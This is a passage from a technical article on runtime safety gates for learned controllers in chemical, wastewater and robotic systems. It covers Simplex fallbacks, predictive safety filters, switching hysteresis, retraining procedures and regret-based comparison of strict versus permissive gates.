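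The two controllers don't have to produce the same output. Running identical software on several computers protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, since every copy contains it. Sha and colleagues want the safety controller to be like an oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to learned controllers, requiring the fallback to maintain or recover safety but not to match what the learned controller can do. On a distillation column, the fallback could make a less pure product or cut the feed.

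Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to decide when to switch to the fallback. The explicit way is to define the safe region in advance with a function h(x) that is positive inside it, and to switch when h falls to a small positive value. (Their printed example has the inequality reversed.) The tank's 240 cm threshold is an explicit rule. The implicit way is to simulate the fallback from the current state, which is safe if the simulated plant stays within its limits for a time T and ends in a small region already known to be safe.

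Rosenthal's gate simulates the proposed targets, whereas a Simplex check simulates the fallback, starting from the state to which the proposal would lead. A proposal can look harmless for 30 minutes and still use up the room that the fallback needs, which only the Simplex simulation would reveal.

Computing the safe region in advance makes the online check fast, but the proofs tend to cover only part of the true region, so the gate switches too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by preparing several safety controllers and combining their precomputed regions to suit current conditions. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Such a delay would hardly matter for a column that gets a new proposal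 every five minutes, but precomputing the regions for a process with dozens of state variables would be much harder.

Eventual recovery may also not be enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing designs for backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course. In a chemical plant, an hour slightly above a temperature limit may ruin a catalyst even if the temperature then returns to normal.

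### The predictive safety filter

Simplex either accepts the learned controller's action or replaces it. A predictive safety filter can also change the action slightly. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, developed the method for linear models and extended it to nonlinear ones in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). In its simplest form, which assumes an accurate model, the filter solves this problem at every time step:

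$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_L-u_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(k),\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad (x_i,u_i)\in Z,\quad x_N\in S$$

Here u_L is the proposed input, x(k) the measured state and f the model. X and U are the limits on states and inputs, and Z is the region where the model is trusted, so the filter includes a kind of support check. S is the terminal safe set, a region in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. It could be the neighbourhood of a stable operating point.

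The constraints are much like those of ordinary MPC, but the objective contains no production cost. It only asks for a first input as close as possible to the proposal. The filter works as follows:

1. It searches for a plan of N inputs that keeps within the limits and ends in S.
2. If it finds one, it applies the first input. When that input equals the proposal, the filter has certified the proposal as safe.
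3. It keeps the rest of the plan as a backup trajectory.
4. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it searches again with a horizon of N − 1, then N − 2, and so on. The unused part of the old plan is always a solution.
5. If the plan runs out, the plant is in S and the known controller takes over.

Suppose the tank's valve now closes evenly, so that the rate of rise can fall by 0.25 cm per second in each 10-second step, and that there is no computing delay. The terminal safe set is a closed valve at any level up to 295 cm, which leaves 5 cm for sensor error. The level is 275 cm, and the learned model outputs a command to keep filling at 1 cm per second. Starting at that rate, the fastest closing sequence is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 cm per second, which raises the level by 25 cm, 5 cm too much. The filter therefore lowers the first rate to 0.875, and the backup sequence becomes 0.875, 0.625,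 0.375, 0.125 and 0, which adds exactly 20 cm. If the model keeps outputting 1 cm per second, the filter follows the backup sequence and the level stops at 295 cm.

A backup plan doesn't have to be good for production. The method in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) accepts a proposed action if it leads to a state from which a safe backup plan exists, even one that performs badly. A short planning horizon is often enough to find such a plan, which keeps the computation manageable.

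Real models have errors, so the full nonlinear method tightens the limits more at each later predicted step. Wabersich and Zeilinger tried it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting. With their settings, the limits shrink by 2% at the first predicted step, and the terminal safe set, 20 steps ahead, shrinks by 38%. The learning method learned to swing the pendulum up in eight attempts without breaking a limit, but broke limits when run without the filter.

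The proof requires a sufficiently small model error and a safe plan at the start. A filter switched on when the tank is already at 290 cm and filling fast has no safe plan to fall back on. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. In *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022), Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig warn that a filter generally can't guarantee safety if it ignores measurement noise and errors in the estimated state.

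### Correcting an action or refusing it

In the tank example, the filter reduced the flow by an eighth, while a gate would have rejected the proposal and perhaps closed the valve. Correcting a proposal usually keeps more of the learned model's benefit than rejecting it, and is a good choice when the proposal is slightly too aggressive and a trustworthy model of the dynamics is available.

Correcting the action with a filter is a poor choice when the gate refused it because the plant was in unfamiliar conditions. A filter that uses the same surrogate would base its correction on the forecasts that are in doubt. A correction can also disrupt a coordinated move. If the learned model raises a column's reflux and boiling rate together and the filter trims only the boiling rate, the plant may end up with a combination that neither the model nor an operator would have chosen. The corrected action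 should therefore pass the support check as well. Operators are also less likely to notice corrections than refusals, so the plant should record the size of each correction and raise an alarm if the filter keeps intervening.

The sources disagree about whether switching or optimisation-based filtering causes chatter, the rapid back-and-forth that wears out valves. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and say that filters vary their output smoothly. Jäger and colleagues attribute it to the filters, because small fluctuations near a boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. Either approach can cause chatter, and a test on the actual valves would be a better guide than a general rule. With Simplex, a latch prevents rapid switching by keeping the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate condition for switching back.

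Blending the two controllers' outputs gives a smoother handover, but Jäger and colleagues caution that the outputs can cancel out. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the average steers straight at it.

### A filter on simulated antibody production

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, tested a predictive filter on a simulated bioreactor that makes antibodies continuously from hamster cells. At least 35% of the product's sugar chains must have a structure called G0, or the plant has to reject it. The cheapest operating point is on this limit, so any disturbance can push the product below it.

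The controller adjusted the mix of a weak and a strong glucose feed every five minutes. It was a simple proportional controller with random variations of 5% added to imitate a learning system, so the study didn't test a learned model. The filter looked three steps, or 15 minutes, ahead. It limited the cells' glucose consumption, which the plant can measure and which determines the G0 level.

In a first comparison, the average cost was 1.43 without the filter and 1.06 with it. Many violations still occurred with the filter because it couldn't predict the disturbances. Adding a safety margin of 0.1 to the consumption limit of 1.67 eliminated the violations, but the process then ran too far from its best operating point. This raised the cost to 1.28, which reversed more than half of the filter's reduction.

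Wang and colleagues then let the system learn the margin by trying slightly larger and smaller values and comparing the costs, and it settled at 0.026. In this main test, the filter cut the average cost by 60%, from 1.34 to 0.53. When the disturbances became 30% smaller, a monitor detected the change in cost and restarted the search, which found a margin of 0.021 with a cost of 0.38.

Learning the margin this way means accepting some violations, which is reasonable for off-specification product but not for an overpressure. The filter also has no terminal safe set, so nothing guarantees that the plant can be kept safe after the 15 minutes, and Wang and colleagues do not prove stability. The study supports using such a filter to save money on quality limits, but a plant would need the stricter version for safety limits.

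### Making the switch

A fallback that has been idle can disturb the plant when it takes over. Suppose the learned model holds a valve at 60% open while the idle PID loop calculates 35%. A plain switch would move the valve by 25 percentage points at once. Bumpless transfer avoids this jump. The course page *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describes an extra controller input, called tracking, that keeps the PID output equal to the actual valve signal while another controller sets the valve. If the proportional term is 10%, the PID controller sets its integral term to 50%, so its output starts at 60% and changes smoothly from there.

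Without tracking, the integral term can also wind up, because an idle loop doesn't control the valve and can't reduce the error. If the term grows by one percentage point per minute, the idle loop's output rises from 35% to 95% in an hour. Rockwell Automation's controller manual *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a common protection that freezes the integral term when the output reaches its maximum or minimum. This isn't enough for an idle fallback, whose output could still be frozen at 100% when the valve is at 60%. Another course page, *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, recommends measuring the valve's position in the field if possible. This also reveals a stuck valve.

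The usual form of bumpless transfer can keep a safety fallback from returning the plant to a safe state. On ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that nearly everyone in his plants expects the setpoint to match the current measurement when a loop goes from manual to automatic. A fallback that did this in the tank would take over at 240 cm and try to hold that level. On a drifting column, it would hold the drifted purity. The valve should start from its current position, but the setpoint should then move to a safe value. In an emergency, even a smooth start may be too slow, since the tank level rises 10 cm for every 10 seconds of delay.

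Detection also takes time. Sha and colleagues prove that their version of Simplex, in which three computers monitor each other, removes a faulty controller within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. With the tank's 10-second period, that is 20 seconds, so the threshold would have to drop from 240 to 230 cm. Slow instruments require a much larger safety margin. If impurity in a column's bottom product rises by 0.1 percentage points a minute and an analyser reports every 10 minutes, the impurity can rise by 2 points in two periods. With a limit of 3%, the switch would have to happen at 1%, which is the column's normal specification. Detecting the drift in time would require a faster indirect measurement, such as a tray temperature.

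### Handing over to an operator

An operator can find causes and solutions that no fallback controller was designed for, but is unreliable as the first response to a refusal. A gate that checks a proposal every five minutes and refuses 10% of them produces about 29 refusals a day. If each one needed a prompt and correct response from the operator, HSE's working assumption of one failure in ten would mean about three failures a day. An automatic fallback should therefore stabilise the plant first, so the operator has time to work out what has happened.

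The human evidence that Hobbs and colleagues review comes from fighter pilots, and it concerns the opposite handover, from human to automation. Their example, Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up, and pilots trusted it partly because the manoeuvre matched their training. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Control-room operators could react the same way to a gate that refuses 29 times a day for no visible reason.

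Taking over a plant without warning is probably harder than giving up control, because the operator has not been steering it and must first find out what state it is in. The alarm should give the reason for the refusal, the limit at risk, what the fallback is doing and how much time is left. If operators run the plant themselves only after a refusal, they practise only in the most difficult conditions. Regular shifts with the learned model switched off would let them practise in easier conditions and show whether the fallback still works.

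## Letting the learned model back in

If the gate never reopens, the plant stays on its fallback controller permanently. Reopening can mean reconsidering one forecast and allowing an action the gate first refused as unfamiliar. It can also mean returning control to the learned model after a fault or a period of drift. That may take days and requires evidence that the cause is gone.

### Admitting an unfamiliar action

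A support check rejects some new actions that are harmless. The Aalborg wastewater study handles these with a rule that Simethy and colleagues call calibrated reopening. The rule combines the support score σ with the spread d, which is the highest predicted peak minus the lowest among the segment test's four forecasts. For the low-oxygen setting described earlier, d was at least 0.0123.

The printed algorithm works as follows:

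1. It forecasts the full run and records whether the peak stays below the limit.
2. It computes σ and d.
3. If σ is above a threshold q, the action counts as unsupported. The algorithm then reopens it if σ ≤ q_σ and d ≤ q_d, and abstains otherwise.
4. If the action is supported, the algorithm refuses it when the full forecast is safe but a segmented one crosses the limit. Otherwise it accepts the action.

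The paper sets both q and q_σ at the 90th percentile of the support scores in the calibration set, so they are equal and step 3 can never reopen anything. For example, if that percentile is 1.00, an action with a score of 1.20 is unsupported, but reopening it would require a score of 1.00 or less. But the paper reports that reopening admitted extra actions at the Agtrup plant, so the software presumably used a different rule.

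The printed algorithm also reopens actions without checking that their forecasts are safe, because step 3 ends before the algorithm uses the result of step 1. Suppose an engineer repairs the first fault by raising q_σ to 1.40. An action scores 1.20, and its four forecasts peak between 0.060 and 0.061, over the limit of 0.0465. The peaks differ by only 0.001, so the algorithm reopens the action even though all four exceed the limit. Step 4 has the same fault for supported actions. Removing every action with an unsafe forecast beforehand would fix both steps.

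A consistent rule needs two different support thresholds and an explicit safety check:

1. Refuse the action unless all four forecasts stay below the limit, with a margin for the surrogate's known error.
2. Accept it if σ is below the inner threshold, and abstain if σ is above the outer one.
3. Between the two thresholds, reopen the action only if d is within its normal range.

The outer threshold is hard to justify with little data. Only five of Avedøre's 64 calibration windows score above the inner threshold. Even if all five turned out safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of such windows that are unsafe would be 45%. Agreement between forecasts adds little to that evidence. A reopened action is therefore better treated as a small, easily reversed, supervised trial than as a certified action.

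### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

Returning control to the model for longer periods can make the gate switch back and forth. Suppose a gate checks a column's support score every minute, switching to the fallback above 1.00 and back to the model below 1.00. The model steers the column towards less familiar conditions, which raises the score by 0.04 a minute, and the fallback lowers it by 0.04 a minute. Starting from 0.98, the score alternates between 1.02 and 0.98, so the gate changes controllers every minute. This chatter gives neither controller time to settle the column.

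The usual cure is hysteresis, which means a stricter threshold for returning than for leaving. A minimum waiting time can be added to it:

| Condition for returning | Minutes under fallback | Minutes under model | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Score below 0.80 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Score below 0.80, after at least 30 minutes | 30 | 13 | about 3 |

The last row assumes that the score levels off at 0.50 under the fallback. None of these rules removes the cause, since the model still steers the column out of its familiar range every time. An engineer might let the gate reopen automatically twice in a shift, then keep it closed after the third refusal until someone has found the reason. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the original Simplex design was stricter and disabled the complex controller after one unsafe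 command until a person re-enabled it.

Phan and colleagues return control to the learned model automatically. In one simulation, a neural network drives a rover and a simple controller brakes when an obstacle gets too close. At the rover's full speed of 0.8 m/s, the braking controller needs 0.41 m: 0.20 m to stop, a safety distance of 0.20 m and 0.01 m for blind spots. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five time steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.40 m, so the network can't trigger another takeover for at least four steps.

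The same reasoning gives a return level for the tank in the previous section, where the fallback takes over at 240 cm and the level can rise by 1 cm per second. If the model should keep control for at least a minute after each return, the level must first fall to 180 cm.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, also returns control to the untrusted controller only inside a smaller, safer region. Enlarging that region lets the untrusted controller run more of the time, but it narrows the gap between the two boundaries and can make the chatter return.

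A distance rule ignores what the learned controller is likely to do next. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the plant under the learned controller and return control to it only if no refusal occurs within a set number of steps. In a 15-minute simulation of the column example, the score would cross 1.00 after 13 minutes, so the gate would stay closed. This method needs a simulator that is accurate over that period.

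Phan and colleagues state that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety. That holds in their design because the rule for leaving the learned model is proven, so the fallback always takes over in time. But a statistical gate misses some unsafe actions, and every return to the learned model exposes the plant to that risk again.

A low support score is also weak evidence that a fault is gone. The fallback returns the plant to familiar conditions even if the model is still as wrong as before, and a sensor frozen at an ordinary value can keep the score low. After a sensor fault, someone should check or replace the sensor before the gate reopens. After fouling or a catalyst change, the engineer should compare the model's recent forecasts with measurements.

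### Minimum waiting times

Stability theory gives another reason for a waiting time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain that rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Their delivery robot uses the learned controller only if

$$x'\in X_S\quad\text{and}\quad t\ge t_F+T_d$$

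Here x′ is the predicted next state under the learned controller, and X_S is the region where the fallback can keep the robot safe. The fallback took over at time t_F, and T_d is the dwell time (the minimum wait).

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a formula for a sufficient dwell time of τ steps:

$$\tau>\frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

After a switch, a deviation from the target can first grow by a factor of κ, and is then multiplied by ρ at each step. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the wait before the next switch is 11 steps, or 55 minutes for a column with five-minute steps. By then the deviation is at most 3 × 0.9¹¹ = 0.94 times its starting size, leaving aside new disturbances. After only five steps the bound is 1.77 times the starting size, and ten switches spaced five steps apart could multiply the deviation by about 300.

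The filter in that paper keeps whichever controller is active in place for the full dwell time. A safety gate can't do this, because the wait would delay a refusal. The wait should apply only to the learned model's return, as it does on the delivery robot. The formula also requires κ and ρ for every controller, and engineers rarely have trustworthy values for a learned one.

Some plants may not need such a rule. In their 2026 robot study, Jäger and colleagues saw an average of one takeover per run, and none lasted longer than 1.05 seconds. They leave open whether a large safe region can prevent chatter without hysteresis.

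### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because we see outcomes only for accepted actions, a good record doesn't justify a looser threshold. A thousand accepted actions without a failure, all with support scores of 1.00 or below, provide no direct evidence about actions with scores between 1.00 and 1.20. A gate that refuses every action produces no outcomes to review, so it could stay shut forever, however good the model is.

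Missing outcomes can also harm training. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. For some networks, they replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and used only the replacement for training. In tests from 1,000 starting points, those networks issued an unsafe command in every run. Networks penalized for their unsafe commands issued none. The simulator could identify an unsafe command without carrying it out, which a real plant can't do.

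Operators sometimes take actions the gate would have refused, which can supply some of the missing outcomes alongside a simulator's estimates. But they tend to act when they expect success, so their success rate may overstate how often refused actions would work. The most direct evidence comes from carrying out a random sample of refused actions with the fallback ready. This may be acceptable for a purity target, where a failure produces some off-specification product, but not for a pressure limit.

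*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to adjust a threshold when the only feedback is whether the chosen threshold succeeded. Its method's success rate approaches a target in the long run. But the method makes a choice in every round and always gets feedback on it, whereas a plant gets no feedback on an action that nobody carries out.

### Opening a threshold as evidence accumulates

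In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) describe a gate that starts shut and opens only as evidence builds up. They built it for language models, such as a hospital's question-answering system, in which an automatic checker grades every answer. The method was published in May 2026, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a process plant.

The method tests a fixed set of candidate thresholds. Each has a running balance that starts at 1 and works like a gambler's bet that the threshold is safe. For every answer the threshold would have let through, the balance changes by the factor

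$$1-\lambda\,(L-\alpha)$$

where L is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, α is the permitted failure rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. Successes raise the balance and failures lower it. If the true failure rate is always at or above α, the bet doesn't gain on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300. The gate uses the loosest threshold whose balance has reached the required level.

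This guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning the engineer can check the results after every case and open the gate as soon as a threshold passes. The binomial bounds described earlier don't allow this. This flexibility requires more data. With 15 thresholds, α = 10% and a 5% chance of wrongly opening the gate at any of them, each balance must reach 300. Under the paper's betting rule, that takes about 470 successes in a row, and an early failure cancels the gain from nearly ten successes. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by using results from a calibration set to set the starting balances.

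The gate never exceeded its error budget in 480 replayed sequences of questions from eight subject areas. In the main comparison, it released 53% of answers on average with budgets between 5% and 25%, which would be far too loose for most safety limits. It released nothing in 9 of 16 tests with deliberately hostile question orders, although the abstract describes the gate as non-refusing in every test.

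The method doesn't need exchangeable data, but it assumes that once a threshold becomes safe, it stays safe. At a wastewater plant, a calm week could lead the method to open the gate just before a storm. The suggested remedy is to restart the method at fixed intervals. Each restart cancels every certificate and uses up about 100 to 400 rounds, or 4 to 17 days for a gate that decides once an hour.

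The missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle. The method grades refused answers too, since a checker can read them even if no patient does. Khosravi and Huo note that a gate which grades only released answers remains valid but can't move beyond its current threshold. In a plant, a gate that starts by blocking every action and learns only from executed actions would therefore never allow any.

Grading a random sample preserves the guarantee, but a 10% sample can make certification take ten times as long. Certification would then require about 4,700 proposals, or more than six months of hourly decisions. The plant would also have to carry out the sampled actions, including those the gate blocked, or rely on a simulator to grade them.

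### Replacing the model after retraining

If the plant has changed permanently, the old model needs retraining, which can happen while the fallback runs the plant. Phan and colleagues retrained the rover's network this way, simulating one step of each command the network would have given. After about 71,000 updates, the number of 1,000 test runs with an unsafe command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

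Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, tested a stricter procedure in June 2026. They used recordings from an experimental loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. The surrogate forecasts 77 temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities for the next 10 seconds. It had to cope with two runs unlike its training data, one of which had an added heat pipe that changed the cooling. The model in use is the champion, and any possible replacement is a challenger:

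1. The champion keeps supplying forecasts, and the software scores them when the measurements arrive. An average error of 5 triggers a warning, and 8 counts as critical.
2. Four warnings in a row can start a small update of the champion. Two critical results in a row, or eight warnings with signs of drift, start the training of challengers in the background on old and new data.
3. A challenger competes with the champion over two evaluation windows. It takes over only if its average error is at least 0.02 lower and it is no worse on several other measures, including the share of warnings and the size of the largest errors.
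4. A waiting period of 4 to 12 windows follows each update, retraining or failed update.
5. The software returns to the last stable champion if a forecast isn't a finite number, or if more than 2% of forecast values fall outside a plausible range.

In the most elaborate version, five language-model agents diagnose errors, suggest which challengers to train and can recommend a veto, but fixed rules make the final decision. The results are averages over two runs with three random seeds each:

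| Version | Average error | Share of forecasts over the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Background retraining alone | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules without agents | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Five agents with background retraining | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The last version improved on the frozen model by a statistically clear margin in this small sample. The intervals for the adaptive versions overlap, so the study doesn't show that the agents beat the fixed rules. Even the best version exceeded the warning level in more than a third of forecasts. The error measure averages temperatures, pressures and flows in their own units, so quantities with large numerical values can dominate it.

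The best version replaced its champion 13 times in six runs. In one heat-pipe run, the first replacement cut the validation error from 8.60 to 5.64, and a later one cut it from 4.74 to 3.16. On the original training data, the final champions had an average error of 1.96, compared with 2.91 for the first one. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that the new models hadn't lost accuracy under the old conditions. But retraining reused those data, so the comparison doesn't test the models on unseen cases.

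The full design returns to the old model after persistent critical errors, but the reported tests had that rule switched off. In those tests, a new champion whose average error rose from 6 to 12 would have stayed in place until a challenger beat it, as long as its forecasts looked plausible. The required improvement of 0.02 is also only about 0.3% of the average error, so with many challengers, some can pass by luck. A plant should turn on the critical-error rule and test challengers for longer.

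Lim and colleagues tested their models' forecasts but did not use the models to control the loop. In a plant, a new surrogate also makes the gate's calibration out of date, because the forecast spreads and error margins were calculated for the old one. The engineer has to recalculate them on data not used to retrain the model or choose the challenger. Until then, the gate should block the new model's actions. Each stored model should keep its own thresholds, so that a rollback restores both. If the plant has changed, the last stable model may be the one that failed, and control should go to the fallback controller.

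## What refusals cost and how to weigh them

Each time a gate refuses a safe action, the plant loses whatever that action would have saved. Reopening the gate sooner recovers some of the loss but lets more unsafe actions through. To compare two gates, or two settings of one gate, an engineer needs a common scale for both kinds of mistake.

### Risk-coverage curves and regret

Suppose a gate ranks ten proposed actions from most to least trusted, and the outcomes turn out to be safe, safe, safe, unsafe, safe, safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe. Loosening the threshold accepts more of the list from the top. Regret is the number of unsafe acceptances U, multiplied by a weight w, plus the number of needless refusals R:

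$$\text{regret}=wU+R$$

| Accepted | Unsafe share of accepted | U | R | Regret, w = 2 | Regret, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 14% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the unsafe share of accepted actions against coverage. With a useful score, the curve rises as coverage grows, though not always smoothly. Here it jumps to 25% at the fourth action and falls to 14% by the seventh. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a gate that refuses at random gives a flat line at the overall failure rate. A gate whose curve lies near that line therefore reduces production without making the accepted actions safer.

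The weight determines where on the curve to operate. In the example, the best choice is to accept seven actions at a weight of 2 and three at a weight of 4, with the same score and curve. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that judging a model only by the cases it accepts ignores this trade-off.

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this area gives too much weight to failures with high confidence scores. They average the joint risk instead, which changed the ranking of scores on five of six datasets. An average over thresholds can help an engineer shortlist scores, but a running plant uses a single threshold, and its regret depends on that threshold.

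### The two-plant replay, rebuilt

Simethy and colleagues replayed recorded windows of operation at Avedøre and Agtrup through three gates: the support check, a strict rule that adds the segment test, and the strict rule with reopening. The software logged each decision before scoring it against the recorded outcome. The paper gives regret at weights of 2, 4 and 8 but not the underlying counts.

The counts follow from the totals, because regret is a straight line in w. For the support check at Avedøre, raising the weight from 2 to 4 raises regret from 34 to 68. That means 17 unsafe acceptances, which account for all 34 points at a weight of 2 and leave no needless refusals. The published unsafe-acceptance rate of 26.6% agrees, since it equals 17/64. The same steps give the other rows:

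| Plant and gate | Unsafe acceptances (inferred) | Needless refusals (inferred) | Regret, w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avedøre (64 windows), support check | 17 | 0 | 34 | 68 | 136 |
| Avedøre, strict rule | 3 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 51 |
| Avedøre, with reopening | 3 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 51 |
| Agtrup (24 windows, inferred), support check | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Agtrup, strict rule | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
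| Agtrup, with reopening | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The strict rule differs from the support check only by the segment test, so the counts also show the effect of that test on real data. At Avedøre, the segment test stopped 14 unsafe actions and 27 safe ones. At least 17 of the 64 windows were unsafe, so at most 47 were safe, and the test blocked at least 57% of the safe ones. In the BSM2 trials described earlier, it blocked 2.4% of the safe approvals. Gaps and noise in the real sensor data may explain some of the difference, but anyone who used the simulator figure to plan for refusals at Avedøre would have badly underestimated them.

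The strict rule's unsafe-acceptance rate of 4.7% at Avedøre also needs careful interpretation, because it is a joint risk, the share of all actions that were both unsafe and accepted. The rule accepted 3 unsafe actions and at most 20 safe ones, so at least 13% of the actions it accepted were unsafe, and this is the relevant figure for an operator whose action has been approved.

### Break-even weights

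Two gates have equal regret when the extra needless refusals of the stricter one exactly offset the unsafe acceptances it avoids:

$$w^*=\frac{R_{\text{strict}}-R_{\text{support}}}{U_{\text{support}}-U_{\text{strict}}}$$

This gives a break-even weight of 27/14, or about 1.9, at Avedøre and 5/2, or 2.5, at Agtrup. The strict rule is better than the support check above those weights and worse below them. With reopening, the Agtrup figure drops to 1.5. An engineer therefore doesn't need a precise weight to choose between the two. If an unsafe acceptance is clearly more than three times as bad as a needless refusal, the strict rule does better in the replay at both plants.

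The break-even weights are uncertain because they depend on so few windows. If the windows are independent, a rough 95% range is 1.0 to 3.7 at Avedøre and 0.5 to 13 at Agtrup. The headline weight of 4 is above the Avedøre range but well inside the Agtrup one. If the segment test had caught one unsafe action at Agtrup instead of two, the break-even weight there would have been 5.

The break-even weight also depends on how common unsafe proposals are. If they were ten times rarer at Avedøre and the test caught the same share of them, it would prevent 1.4 unsafe acceptances in 64 windows while still refusing at least 27 safe actions. The break-even weight would then be at least 19. A test worth using during a risky energy-saving campaign may therefore not be worth using in routine operation.

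The replay table should also include a policy of refusing everything, which is equivalent to using no learned model. At Avedøre, this policy would have a regret of at most 47, one point for each safe window. The support check does worse, with a regret of 68 at the headline weight of 4, and so does the strict rule at a weight of 8, with 51. At Agtrup, the published acceptance rates imply 20 safe windows, so refusing everything would have a regret of 20, and all three gates do better than that at every weight shown.

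### Where the 43.6% comes from

The paper's main result is that reopening cuts the two plants' combined regret by 43.6% compared with the support check, from 78 to 44 at a weight of 4. Simethy and colleagues attribute this gain to Agtrup, but in their table Avedøre contributes 29 of the 34 points (68 down to 39) and Agtrup contributes 5 (10 down to 5).

Agtrup accounts for the whole benefit of reopening over the strict rule, a drop of two windows from 46 to 44. Reopening can only recover actions that the support check refused. The check refused no safe actions at Avedøre and two at Agtrup, and reopening recovered both. So nearly all of the headline reduction comes from adding the segment test, and the evidence for reopening is two windows at one plant. Reopening let through no unsafe actions at Agtrup, but with 15 acceptances that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

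### The same policies in the simulator

For the three groups of BSM2 scenarios described earlier, Simethy and colleagues also report each policy's regret over 12 steps. It is an average on a different scale, which the paper doesn't define. The last column gives the share of the improvement from acting without a gate, relative to never acting, that each policy keeps:

| Policy | Unsafe choices | Regret | Improvement kept |
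|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, best predicted action | 1 of 3 | 1.983 | 100% |
| Support check | 3 of 3 | 2.661 | 44% |
| Strict rule | 0 of 3 | 2.984 | 18% |
| Strict rule with reopening | 0 of 3 | 2.912 | 24% |
| Never act | – | 3.201 | 0% |

Reopening keeps about a quarter of what the ungated model gains. Giving up the rest may be justified to avoid unsafe choices, but the regret column doesn't support that conclusion. The ungated model has the lowest regret, even though one of its three choices was unsafe. The support check chose an unsafe action every time and still scores better than both safe policies. Whatever its scale, the regret measure evidently penalizes breaking the limit only lightly compared with the savings from acting, so an engineer who used it to select a policy would remove the gate.

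Three groups are also too few to rank the safe policies. The gap between 2.984 and 2.912 could come from a single group, and zero unsafe choices in three is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 71%.

### Energy savings and nitrous oxide

The savings at stake in wastewater aeration are modest. In BSM2, the safe low-oxygen settings saved a median of 2.41%, compared with up to 7.02% for the unsafe ones. The paper gives 7.02% as the top of the unsafe range in its text but as a median in a figure caption. If it is the top, a plant that keeps to the typical safe setting gives up at most 4.6 percentage points of savings.

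That energy saving can also increase the plant's climate impact if it raises nitrous oxide emissions. Suppose aeration during the affected period uses 1,000 kWh, and each kilowatt-hour causes 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. A 7.02% saving avoids 7 kg. Nitrous oxide warms the climate about 265 times as much as carbon dioxide per kilogram, so an extra 26 grams of it cancels the benefit. This trade-off matters particularly at Avedøre. According to State of Green's *Denmark's largest wastewater utility company is now climate positive*, nitrous oxide makes up nearly half of the emissions of BIOFOS, the utility that runs the plant, and energy use causes most of the rest.

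A refusal in the tempting region is therefore often correct, and correct refusals add nothing to regret. The needless refusals that matter are of settings near the 2.41% median, and each adds little. This favours a fairly strict gate on aeration. The same gate could waste a lot of money in a process where the safe improvements are large.

### Choosing the weight from plant costs

A weight implies a probability at which the plant should stop accepting. If an action has probability p of being unsafe, accepting it costs pw on average and refusing it costs 1 − p. Accepting is therefore better when

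$$p<\frac{1}{1+w}$$

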